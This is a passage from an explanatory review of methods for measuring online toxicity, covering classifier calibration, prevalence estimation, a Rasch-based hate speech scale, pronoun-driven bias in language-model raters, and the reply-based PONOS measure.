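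False positives matter most when toxicity is rare. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, about half of all flagged posts are false positives, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

The correction can also make a false trend worse. In Yue and Vance's data, labels from the language model Claude Haiku showed toxicity rising by 0.93 points with each level of replies, although human labels showed a slight fall. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the rise to 2.02 points. The correction subtracts the same f at every level, which leaves the trend unchanged, and then divides by r − f, here about 0.46, which magnifies it. Haiku's false positive rate rose with reply depth, and a single f cannot account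 for that.

### Calibrating once and extrapolating

Wu and Resnick's method, Calibrate-Extrapolate, uses the whole range of scores instead of a single threshold. Researchers label a sample from a base collection, then estimate the prevalence of toxic texts in other collections from their scores alone. They must assume either a stable calibration curve (texts with a given score are equally likely to be toxic in every collection) or stable densities (toxic and harmless texts each keep the same spread of scores across collections).

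Suppose a classifier gives only low or high scores, and people have labelled 1,000 comments from the base.

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base collection | 800 comments, 40 toxic | 200 comments, 100 toxic |
| New collection | 700 comments | 300 comments |

In the base collection, 14% of comments are toxic. If the curve is stable, 5% of low-scoring comments and 50% of high-scoring comments are still toxic in the new collection. Its 700 low-scoring and 300 high-scoring comments then include 35 + 150 = 185 toxic comments, or 18.5%.

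If the densities are stable, 71% of toxic comments (100 of 140) and 12% of harmless ones (100 of 860) still score high. For 30% of the new collection to score high, about 31% of it must be toxic. The same scores give an estimate of 18.5% if we assume a stable curve and 31% if we assume stable densities. With a stable curve, the estimate is always between 5% and 50% in this example. With stable densities, it is 0% if fewer than 12% of the comments score high, and 100% if more than 71% do.

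Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated collections of 20,000 texts, for which they knew the true prevalence.

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
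| Curve | Weak | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the weak classifier was off by as much as 65 points, compared with at most about 7 for the strong one. A classifier that separates toxic from harmless texts well is therefore useful even if its raw scores are badly calibrated.

They then estimated the toxicity of comments on news stories for each week of 2022, using equal numbers of comments from each platform on every story. Over the year, YouTube had the highest prevalence and Reddit the lowest, at 7.75%. Towards the end of the year, Twitter was less toxic than Reddit if the densities were stable, but more toxic if the curves were stable. Sampling error was small by comparison, so scoring more comments would not have shown which of the two was more toxic.

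When Perspective changed in May 2022, estimates based on stable curves hardly moved, while those based on stable densities fell sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer stable curves for toxicity, since people are unlikely to have become more polite that same week. But a method that dampens every change would also give steady estimates when toxicity had changed. Labelling a second sample from a later period would be a better test, because it would show directly whether the curves or the densities had stayed the same.

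The University of Michigan's *H|O|T Speech Metric* applied the method regularly to estimate the share of comments on top news stories that people would call hateful, offensive or toxic. It showed no significant rise in that share on X, formerly Twitter, between Elon Musk's purchase in October 2022 and June 2023. This is evidence against a large increase in the kinds of abuse that Perspective recognises. But an increase in abuse that Perspective gives low scores could have gone unnoticed until the next calibration.

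### Using scores only to choose what to label

Wu and Resnick advise against estimating prevalence without human labels for calibration. They see little use for a classifier when only one estimate is needed, since people can label a random sample and count the toxic ones. But if toxic texts are rare, a random sample contains few of them, and classifier scores can help researchers find more.

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, used classifiers to pick out Reddit comments that might break widely shared norms, and people then decided whether they did. They estimated that 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016 broke a norm (95% confidence interval 5.36–7.13%), compared with 4.28% in 2020–2021 (2.50–6.26%). The intervals overlap, so the fall is uncertain.

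Pinterest does something similar every day, as Dobi and colleagues describe. Posts with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, and each sampled post is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. If the risk scores get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. But Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, and that model's errors can still affect the estimate. The company checks the labels against human ones.

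Human labels can also correct a classifier's predictions, which is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. Suppose a classifier's probabilities average 10% over a million comments. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the probabilities average 10.5%, but people call only 7.5% of the comments toxic. The predictions are 3 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the million is 7%. The labelled sample has to come from the collection under study. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found in simulations that the method becomes biased when the true rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the collection.

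Yue and Vance developed Threadsafe, a version for estimating trends, which uses classifier scores to select the comments whose labels would improve the estimate most. Its estimates are unbiased however bad the classifier is, and a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise previously found with Haiku.

### A scale built from survey questions

All these methods rely on yes-or-no labels, so they can show how likely people are to call a text toxic but not how bad it is. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built an interval scale for hate speech that runs from support for a group to calls for genocide. They had 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rate comments from a pool of 50,070 by answering ten questions, such as whether a comment was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, or called for violence.

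They combined the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. For comment n, question i and rater j, it compares the chance of answer k with the chance of the next milder answer, k − 1:

log(p<sub>nijk</sub> / p<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>) = θ<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>

- θ<sub>n</sub> is the comment's position on the hate speech scale, which is what the researchers want to know.
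- δ<sub>i</sub> is the question's difficulty. "Does it call for genocide?" has a higher difficulty than "Is it disrespectful?", because a comment must be more hateful before people say yes.
- α<sub>j</sub> is the rater's severity. A severe rater, like an examiner who rarely gives top marks, is slower to choose the more hateful answer.
- τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra step needed to move from answer k − 1 to answer k, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

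Suppose a comment has θ = 2, the question has δ = 1, and τ is 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the logarithm is 1, so the more hateful answer is 2.7 times as likely as the milder one. For a rater with a severity of 2, the logarithm is −1, so the milder answer is 2.7 times as likely. The two raters will often disagree, but the model accounts for this through their severities and gives the comment the same θ.

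Each one-unit increase in θ multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by 2.7 anywhere on the scale, so it makes sense to average the values.

The model can separate a rater's severity from a comment's hatefulness only if raters score some of the same comments. Each rater therefore scored 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and each ordinary comment was assigned to four raters. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

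Perspective's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.66 with this scale, and its identity attack score only 0.42. A model that Kennedy and colleagues trained to predict the scale reached 0.84. Researchers could run any classifier on these comments and fit a curve from its scores to θ, but the result would be a measure of hate speech, not toxicity. For example, a crude insult to a mayor belongs low on this scale. A toxicity scale would need its own questions and raters. Paying the raters for the hate speech scale cost about $78,000, at $7 per worker.

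In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) tested whether the scale depends on who answers the questions. They built a second scale from nine language models' answers to the same ten questions about 5,990 of the comments. They then shifted one scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The scales put comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale, so one shift could not make the two scales match. Even carefully built interval scales may therefore differ in their distances when they give nearly the same order.

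### Which ready-made classifier to use

A common scale is of little use if the classifiers were built to detect the wrong thing. Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, examined 3,481 political comments that crowd workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, using definitions close to those behind three popular classifiers. Insults and name-calling made all three labels more likely, but the strongest predictor of each label was how readily the raters applied it in general. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.5 for all three labels. Social scientists usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

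Their advice takes the form of a decision tree with eight questions, which come down to three checks:

- Does the classifier's definition match the concept under study, and does it name features that a rater can see in the text?
- If it matches only in part, can the user adapt the classifier, or is the study mainly about insults and name-calling?
- Did the raters see the definition, with guidance on its vague terms?

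Perspective's raters had to judge whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, but they could not observe whether anyone left. By these checks, Perspective is a reasonable choice for a study of insults but a poor one for a study of why people leave. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues had not yet tested whether the tree leads people to better choices.

Differences between raters also limit what calibration can do. If one team calibrates A with lenient raters and another calibrates B with strict ones, 20% from A and 20% from B will not mean the same thing. A common scale requires calibrating both classifiers to human labels made by the same raters using the same definition. This is still possible for Perspective after it closes, because Hartmann and colleagues' archive of its scores includes Jigsaw's news comments, which already have human labels. Researchers can run a new classifier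 on those comments and fit both classifiers' calibration curves to the same labels.

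## Do language models used as raters give comparable measurements?

As Perspective closes, Yue and Vance expect researchers to turn to language models to measure toxicity online. Their advantage is that a researcher can describe in a prompt what to look for instead of accepting Jigsaw's definition. Bonagiri and colleagues found that language models given only a description of the task identified harmful YouTube videos better than Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint did. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved the results further.

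But a rater that finds more of the harmful texts can still give misleading comparisons if it makes more errors in some parts of a discussion than in others. Yue and Vance found an error of this kind in all seven language models they tested. The models tend to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance showed Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, the 1.25 million news comments one at a time and asked it the same four-level question that the human raters had answered. Haiku rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but rated it as not toxic when "you" was changed to "they".

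Among comments that most human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Haiku.

This matters for research on conversations because replies usually address someone. The word "you" appears in 23% of the non-toxic comments that start a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's false alarms therefore become more common further down a thread, so toxicity seemed to rise with reply depth when Haiku labelled the comments. The table shows how much the share of flagged comments changes with each level of replies, on the same comments.

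| Rater | Comments flagged | Change per reply level, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 7.6% | −0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | +0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | −0.63 |
| Detoxify, set to flag 7.6% | 7.6% | +0.01 |
| IMSYPP, usual setting | 37.3% | −0.81 |

Haiku and Qwen, an open model, were given the same prompt but produced opposite trends. A researcher using Haiku would conclude that discussions become more toxic as they go on, while one using Qwen would conclude that they become less toxic.

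Language models can also get comparisons between communities wrong. The comments come from many news sites, and in 74 pairs of sites, one clearly had a larger share of toxic comments than the other according to human labels. Haiku reversed the order in 16 of those pairs.

Part of the problem is that Haiku flags so many comments, but the bias remained when every model had to flag the same share of comments as the human raters did. All seven models still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. When Haiku and Sonnet gave ratings from 0 to 100, the false rise with depth fell to 0.39 points per level for Haiku and 0.49 for Sonnet. Four of the five open models had a false rise of about 0.2 points, and Google's Gemma 3 had none.

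Yue and Vance also ran seven older classifiers at two thresholds each. None of these 14 settings showed nearly as large a rise in false alarms with reply depth as Haiku did. Detoxify also over-flags comments containing "you", but it flags so few harmless comments that this has little effect on the trend. Because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, this result is somewhat reassuring about earlier findings on reply depth that relied on Perspective.

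The bias also appears outside news sites. On Reddit, Wikipedia talk pages and the social network Gab, Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 3 to 8 points more often than those without, even when the prompt asked only about hate speech, abuse or personal attacks. It did not do so in conversations between people and chatbots. The only commercial models in the study were Claude models, so it is unknown how far other companies' models share the bias.

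### Changing only the pronouns

Comments that contain "you" may differ from others in ways that affect the models' scores, such as being more argumentative. Yue and Vance therefore took a 5% sample of the articles and rewrote all 24,116 comments that contained "you", replacing second-person pronouns with third-person ones and changing nothing else. Haiku's trend fell from 1.23 points per level above the human trend to 0.40 above it, so the pronouns accounted for two thirds of the false rise. For Sonnet, they accounted for 73%.

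The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless replies, raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Mechanical edits sometimes produce bad grammar, so Yue and Vance also had Sonnet paraphrase comments twice, once with "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions.

The models may be right and the human raters too lenient. No human rater marked "You're lecturing a fence post" as toxic, but Haiku flagged it, and many readers would find it rude. The rewritten version, "They're lecturing a fence post", is arguably milder because it insults somebody else. No human judged the rewritten comments, so we don't know whether people would also have changed their verdicts.

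Two other findings make this objection a less plausible explanation of the trend. Different raters, who could see the comment each reply answered and so knew who "you" meant, also found no rise with depth. And among comments that no rater marked as toxic, insulting or obscene, Haiku's false alarm rate still rose from 8% for comments without "you" to 43% for those with four or more. False alarms should have been rare in this group if Haiku were only detecting mild rudeness.

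### Showing the model the earlier comment

The original human raters judged each comment alone, and so did Haiku. A model that also sees the earlier comment might recognise that "you" refers to that comment's author. But when Yue and Vance showed Haiku the earlier comment, the gap between its trend and the human one among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

Rewriting the pronouns also helped less in this version of the test. Among replies where either comment addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise. Something else about an exchange seems to raise Haiku's toxicity scores.

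Context also affected people and models differently in measurements of whether toxicity spreads. Among human raters who saw only the reply, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.5 times as likely to be judged toxic as a reply to a harmless one. Among those who saw both comments, it was 3.4 times as likely. For Haiku, adding the earlier comment lowered the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2. Hartmann and colleagues want a replacement for Perspective to take account of the conversation, but these results show that giving a model the conversation doesn't guarantee that it will use it as people do.

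### Errors that follow the conversation

A rater can produce a false trend if it wrongly flags harmless comments more often in one place than another. Suppose 8% of comments are toxic both at the top of a thread and deep inside it. A model catches 60% of the toxic comments in both places, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at the top and 15% of those deep in the thread. It would then flag about 9% of all comments at the top and 19% of those deep in the thread, even though toxicity is equally common in both places.

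| For every 1,000 comments | Top of the thread | Deep in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 80 |
| Toxic and flagged | 48 | 48 |
| Harmless but flagged | 46 | 138 |
| All flagged | 94 | 186 |

The flag rate rises from 9.4% to 18.6%, although toxicity hasn't changed at all.

Yue and Vance prove that any such trend can be split exactly into three parts. If r is the share of toxic comments that the rater flags overall, and f the share of harmless ones, then

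measured trend = (r − f) × real trend + effect of uneven false alarms + effect of uneven detection.

If errors are equally common everywhere, only the first part remains. It makes a real trend look weaker but can't reverse it as long as the rater flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. Only the other two parts can create or reverse a trend.

Haiku flagged 65.1% of toxic comments and 18.8% of harmless ones, a difference (r − f) of 0.46. If these rates had been the same at every level, the human trend of −0.12 points per level would have appeared as −0.06. Differences between levels in the false-alarm rate added 0.94 points, and differences in the detection rate added 0.04. These three figures sum to the measured trend of +0.93, apart from rounding.

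A researcher can therefore check a model by taking only the comments that people call harmless and seeing whether the model flags more of them at greater depth. False alarms rose by 0.01 points per level of depth for a single human rater and by 1.02 points for Haiku.

### Why high agreement does not rule this out

Researchers usually validate a language model by having people label a few hundred texts and reporting how often the model agrees with them. That figure combines errors from all parts of the conversation, so it can't show where they occur.

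If a model reaches a kappa of 0.9 on the news comments and flags as many of them as the human raters do, it disagrees with the human majority on only 1.4% of the comments, or about 17,600. These errors can produce a rise of 1.65 points per level if the model misses toxic comments mainly near the top of threads and raises false alarms mainly at the bottom, or a fall of 1.30 points if it does the reverse. A kappa of 0.9 is compatible with any trend between these two, because the deepest comments have the most influence on the slope.

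These are the most extreme possibilities, and a real model's errors are unlikely to follow such a damaging pattern. Across all the raters that Yue and Vance tested, higher agreement usually meant less distortion, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. On news comments, the language models had kappas of only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. A routine check of agreement would therefore have given some warning, but it would not have helped much in choosing between the models. When all seven flagged the same share of comments, the two Claude models agreed best with people and distorted the trend most.

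### Prompts, scales and definitions

If a prompt can set what a model looks for, an instruction to ignore the word "you" might also work. The next table shows how several changes affected Haiku on the 5% sample. The last column is the difference between Haiku's trend and the human trend, in points per reply level.

| Haiku's instructions | Kappa | Excess over the human trend |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.25 | 1.24 |
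| Told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Given eight labelled examples | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| Allowed to reason at length first | 0.23 | 2.07 |
| Asked for a rating from 0 to 100, flagging as many as people do | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Telling Haiku about the problem made it worse. Adding examples to the original prompt improved agreement but also increased the false trend, so a researcher comparing the two prompts by agreement would choose the one with the larger false trend. The rating from 0 to 100 worked best but did not remove the false trend.

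Studies also have good reasons to use different prompts. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) gives its language model a definition of toxicity written for discussions among programmers, with separate scores for hostility towards a person and harsh words about code. This suits GitHub, but it makes the share of conversations rated toxic hard to compare with the share from a study of news comments.

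In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 600 news comments under four published definitions of hate speech. Switching between definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording a definition without changing its meaning changed 1.4% to 2.2%.

Very few of the comments were hateful, so even these small percentages matter. Gemma 4 labelled 0.3% of the comments (about 2) hateful under the strictest definition and 2.8% (about 17) under the broadest. The ratio is uncertain because the counts are so small, but two studies with different definitions could use the same model on the same comments and report very different amounts of hate speech.

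A model's verdicts may change with the definition it is given even if it doesn't apply that definition correctly. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts by different rules. One rule prohibited harmful intent, and another prohibited usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder breaks the first rule but not the second, because it contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 classified it as breaking both.

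In a collection of real messages to chatbots, some texts broke one of these two rules but not the other. The four models gave the correct pair of verdicts for only 6% to 17% of those texts. The verdicts counted as correct came from applying fixed formulas to another language model's scores. On a sample of 200 texts, these reference verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. Newer models now exist and may do better.

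The answer scale also affects toxicity ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, four answer scales and three prompt lengths into 120 raters. Each rated 521 sentences for toxicity, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the answer scale shifted a rater's average by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which the models tended to overrate toxicity, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".

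Overall, though, Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most of these raters reliable. On average, a rater's mean toxicity score was only 0.16 points from the human mean, whereas Perspective's was 0.82 points too low and Detoxify's 1.03. The comparison is unfair to the classifiers, because it treats their probabilities as ratings of severity. The test used single sentences that a language model had written to cover a range of toxicity, so it could not detect errors that depend on a comment's place in a conversation. Its favourable result therefore doesn't contradict the findings about "you".

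No model was best under all twelve combinations of scale and prompt. Six models came first under at least one, and GLM-5.3 ranked anywhere from first to ninth. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging the ratings of several models. Averaging three reduced the deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35%. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, such as flagging "you" too often.

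A model may label the same texts differently when given the same prompt again. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel their sample, 2.4% of its labels changed, with almost no effect on the trend. Mamaev and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time. When they repeated one batch with the same prompt in a test on fake news, all 50 labels changed. Labelling each text separately is safer than labelling in batches.

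### Correcting a trend with human labels

Human labels can correct a false trend if people label a separate sample of comments from each place being compared. In the invented thread above, 8% of comments are toxic at both the top and the bottom, but the model flags 9.4% at the top and 18.6% at the bottom. If people labeled one sample with equal numbers of comments from both places, they would find an average error of 6 points, and subtracting that from both rates would leave the false rise unchanged. With separate samples, they would find errors of 1.4 points at the top and 10.6 at the bottom, and subtracting those gives 8% in both places.

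Yue and Vance's Threadsafe automates this kind of sampling:

1. The language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small first sample, a tenth of the total they will label.
3. A statistical model learns from these labels to predict the human verdict on every other comment, using its scores and its place in the conversation.
4. People label more comments in four rounds. A comment is more likely to be chosen if it has a large influence on the trend and its label is hard to predict. After each round, the statistical model learns from the new labels.
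5. The final estimate combines the predictions for all comments with a correction from the labelled ones, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of being chosen.

Because those chances are known, errors in the predictions cancel out on average, so a poor language model only means that people have to label more comments.

Yue and Vance tested the cost by simulating the procedure on comments that already had human labels. For the trend with reply depth, the typical margins of error were:

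| Comments labelled by people | Margin of error, points per level |
|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

With 1,000 labels, the margin of error is small enough to rule out the rise in toxicity measured with Haiku, but even 8,000 labels are too few to tell whether toxicity falls slightly or stays the same. Measuring how strongly toxic comments attract toxic replies takes more labeling, because people must label both comments in each pair. Detecting a model's error in this measure usually took at least 8,000 labels, and sometimes 16,000 were not enough.

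Each label in these tests was the majority verdict of several people, most often four, so 1,000 labels represent roughly 4,000 judgements. Using one person per label would be cheaper, but it made the margins about 1.5 times as wide. The method also sends annotators many of the comments most likely to be toxic, which exposes them to more abuse.

As with calibration, corrected results are comparable only if the human raters worked in the same way. In one set of replies to news comments, raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while raters who also saw the comments being answered called 1.2% toxic.

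## How can toxicity be measured from the replies a post receives?

In *Redefining Toxicity*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) propose measuring a post's toxicity from the replies it receives instead of asking a rater or a classifier to judge the text. They regard toxicity as the stress that a message causes by breaking a group's norms, and treat negative replies as a visible sign of that stress.

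They call their measure PONOS, for Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments (*ponos* is also Greek for pain). The second version of their paper, dated 31 May 2025, two months after the first, defines it as

PONOS = number of negative replies / number of all replies.

A sentiment model sorts the replies into positive, neutral and negative. Suppose the remark "Only an idiot would trust this mayor" gets ten replies, of which six are negative, one is neutral and three are positive. Its PONOS is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the other four replies were all enthusiastic, because the formula treats neutral and positive replies alike. A post without replies has no PONOS, since the formula would divide by zero.

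### Three variants

Berezin and colleagues also describe three variants. PONOS-Net takes positive replies into account, PONOS-Weighted gives some replies more weight than others, and PONOS-Early uses only the early replies. The table applies a simple form of each to the remark about the mayor, with upvotes as the weights. The assumed upvotes are 20 for each positive reply, 4 for the neutral one and 6 for each negative one. Two of the first five replies are also assumed to be negative.

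| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PONOS | 6 of 10 replies | 0.60 |
| Net | (6 negative − 3 positive) / 10 | 0.30 |
| Weighted | 36 of 100 upvotes | 0.36 |
| Early | 2 of the first 5 replies | 0.40 |

Each variant has a drawback. A net score is zero whenever approval and disapproval balance, even if some people disapproved, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean twice as much disapproval as 0.3. Weighting replies by upvotes includes people who vote but don't write, but it lets a few popular replies dominate. With these weights, the ten replies carry only about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. Using only early replies helps a moderator who can't wait for the discussion to end, but it leaves fewer replies to measure.

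Scoring a post before anyone has replied requires predicting the replies, and Berezin and colleagues look for a model that can do this. A predicted PONOS is a model's output, like a toxicity score. Until the replies arrive, nobody can check it by counting them.

### The claimed advantages

Berezin and colleagues claim four advantages over classifier scores:

- PONOS has a plain meaning, the share of replies that are negative.
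- It adapts to a community's norms, dialect and humour without anyone having to describe them.
- It has a statistical basis, because the share of negative replies approaches the community's true rate of disapproval as replies accumulate.
- It is on a ratio scale, so a post that scores 0.6 met with twice the disapproval of one that scores 0.3.

The meaning of a reply-based score is plainer than that of a Perspective score, but it depends on what counts as negative. Berezin and colleagues had annotators label each reply as approval, neutral or condemnation, and record whether the reaction was aimed at the comment or at its subject. "This is heartbreaking" is negative in tone but condemns nobody, so a general-purpose sentiment model might count it when these annotators would not. Even with clear categories, two careful people could score the same thread differently. Any two of the four annotators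 whose labels the researchers kept agreed on 67.8% of the replies on average, with a kappa of 0.48.

The claim about local norms is better supported. Berezin and colleagues collected their data from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit community whose rules explicitly encourage African American English and slang. A classifier may flag a friendly greeting there because it contains a reclaimed slur. Members would recognise the greeting as friendly and reply accordingly, so its PONOS should be low without anyone having to write a rule about the word.

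But the members' replies are in the same dialect, and a sentiment model has to classify them. If it labels friendly slang as negative, the bias will come from scoring the replies instead of the post. Berezin and colleagues recruited only Black American annotators, which makes the human labels more trustworthy for this community but doesn't make the sentiment model more accurate on the dialect.

Communities can also state their norms directly. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines on harmful AI-generated images for two groups, people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. They then tested existing systems on 2,400 images labelled under these guidelines. The F1 scores were 0.32 and 0.37, lower than random guessing would give. Further work raised the scores, but they remained far below the score of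 about 0.9 that detectors reach on general toxicity.

Guidelines take more work than counting replies, and these results suggest that models don't apply them well. But guidelines let the affected group set the standard. PONOS reflects the norms of whoever replies, and on a large forum few of those people may have dwarfism.

### Two replies out of four

PONOS gives the exact share of a post's replies that are negative, so if two out of four are negative, it is 0.5. It becomes uncertain when researchers use it to estimate the true rate of disapproval in the wider community.

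Even if the repliers were a random sample of the community, a few replies would say little about it. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true share. For an observed share p among n replies, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike the simplest formula for a margin of error, it still gives a sensible range when none or all of the replies are negative.

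| Negative replies | PONOS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.0 | 0.00 to 0.49 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Berezin and colleagues collected 401,931 posts with 15.9 million comments, or about 40 per post, though many posts may have only a handful. They had people label replies to 56 messages, with four to seven labelled replies per message. Even with seven, the interval for a score near 0.5 is about 0.6 wide.

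Ratios between scores are even more uncertain. Suppose 24 of 40 replies to one post are negative and 12 of 40 replies to another. The scores are 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a ratio of 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.4. The first post probably drew more disapproval, but the ratio is only a rough estimate of how much more.

Small numbers of replies also distort rankings. Suppose 30% of a forum's community disapproves of each post. Then 30% of posts with a single reply will get the highest possible score, 8% of posts with four replies will score at least 0.75, and almost none with 40 replies will. A list of the forum's "most toxic" posts would consist largely of posts with few replies. Ranking posts by the lower end of the interval avoids this, because a post whose only reply is negative then scores 0.21, while a post with 50 negative replies out of 100 scores 0.40.

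A forum's average PONOS can differ widely from the share of its replies that are negative. If one post has 100 replies, 20 of them negative, and four others have only one reply each, all negative, the average PONOS of the five posts is 0.84, but only 23% of all the replies are negative. This is because the average gives each post equal weight, regardless of how many replies it has. Two studies of the same forum could each report a different one of these figures as its toxicity.

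All of these intervals assume that people reply independently, but they read each other's replies first. An angry early reply may encourage others to join in, or make them feel that the point has been made. If the correlation between any two replies is ρ, then n replies carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 replies are worth about 17, and the interval around 0.5 widens to 0.29–0.71. A million replies would be worth no more than 20. The share of negative replies would then settle on a value that partly reflects how that particular discussion happened to start, instead of approaching the community's rate of disapproval.

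Researchers who compare communities face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since posts in one community resemble each other. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which counts toxic posts in Reddit communities about AI, reports odds of toxicity 9.23 times as high in polarised communities as in general ones. The interval around this estimate, from 6.4 to 12.5, comes from resampling whole communities instead of single posts. A comparison based on PONOS could similarly resample whole discussions.

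### Who replies

The community that Berezin and colleagues studied has 5.8 million members, and the average post gets about 40 comments. The commenters are people who cared enough to answer, so they are not a random sample of the members, or even of those who saw the post.

Suppose 10,000 people read a post and 1,000 of them disapprove of it. If 2% of those who disapprove reply, and 0.2% of the others do, the post gets 20 negative replies and 18 others. Its PONOS is 0.53, although only 10% of its readers disapproved. In general, if readers who disapprove are k times as likely to reply as the rest, then

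odds that a reply is negative = k × odds that a reader disapproves.

Here k is 10. More replies would narrow the Wilson interval, but around 0.53 instead of 0.10.

If k were the same for every post, PONOS would still put posts in the right order, but the ratios would be wrong. At the same reply rates, a second post that 20% of readers disapprove of would get a PONOS of 0.71, only 1.4 times the first post's score despite twice the disapproval. k is also unlikely to be the same everywhere. On a site with a downvote button, people can show disapproval without writing anything, so negative replies may be rarer there. Moderators also change the score when they delete replies. If a post has 40 replies, 20 of them negative, and moderators delete the 10 most abusive, its PONOS falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

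Self-selection can also hide disapproval. People who have left a discussion don't reply, so a post that drives out everyone it insults may get replies only from those who enjoyed it. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses harm that people suffer in silence.

Paid raters avoid some of these problems. Researchers can decide whom to ask and ensure that everyone answers. The share of raters who call a comment toxic is also a proportion, with a margin of error and a true zero. The statistical argument for PONOS therefore favours it over uncalibrated classifier scores but not over human labels. PONOS still has advantages over paid raters, because its repliers cost nothing, know the context, and chose to react to the post.

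### Counting with a sentiment model

People can't label 15.9 million comments by hand, so a program has to identify the negative ones. Berezin and colleagues compared six sentiment models on 273 replies that people had labelled. Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba, found 80% of the negative replies, and 76% of the replies it labelled negative were negative. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, found only 22% of the negative replies, and 63% of those it labelled negative were negative. For every 100 replies that people labelled negative, Qwen 3 would therefore label about 105 negative and RoBERTa about 35.

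These errors change PONOS the same way a classifier's errors change its flag rate. If a sentiment model catches a share r of the negative replies and wrongly counts a share f of the other replies as negative, the measured PONOS is f + (r − f) × p, where p is the true share of negative replies.

The next table uses the two recall figures from the test. The false alarm rates, 10% for model A and 5% for model B, are assumptions.

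| True share of negative replies | Measured by A (catches 80%) | Measured by B (catches 22%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

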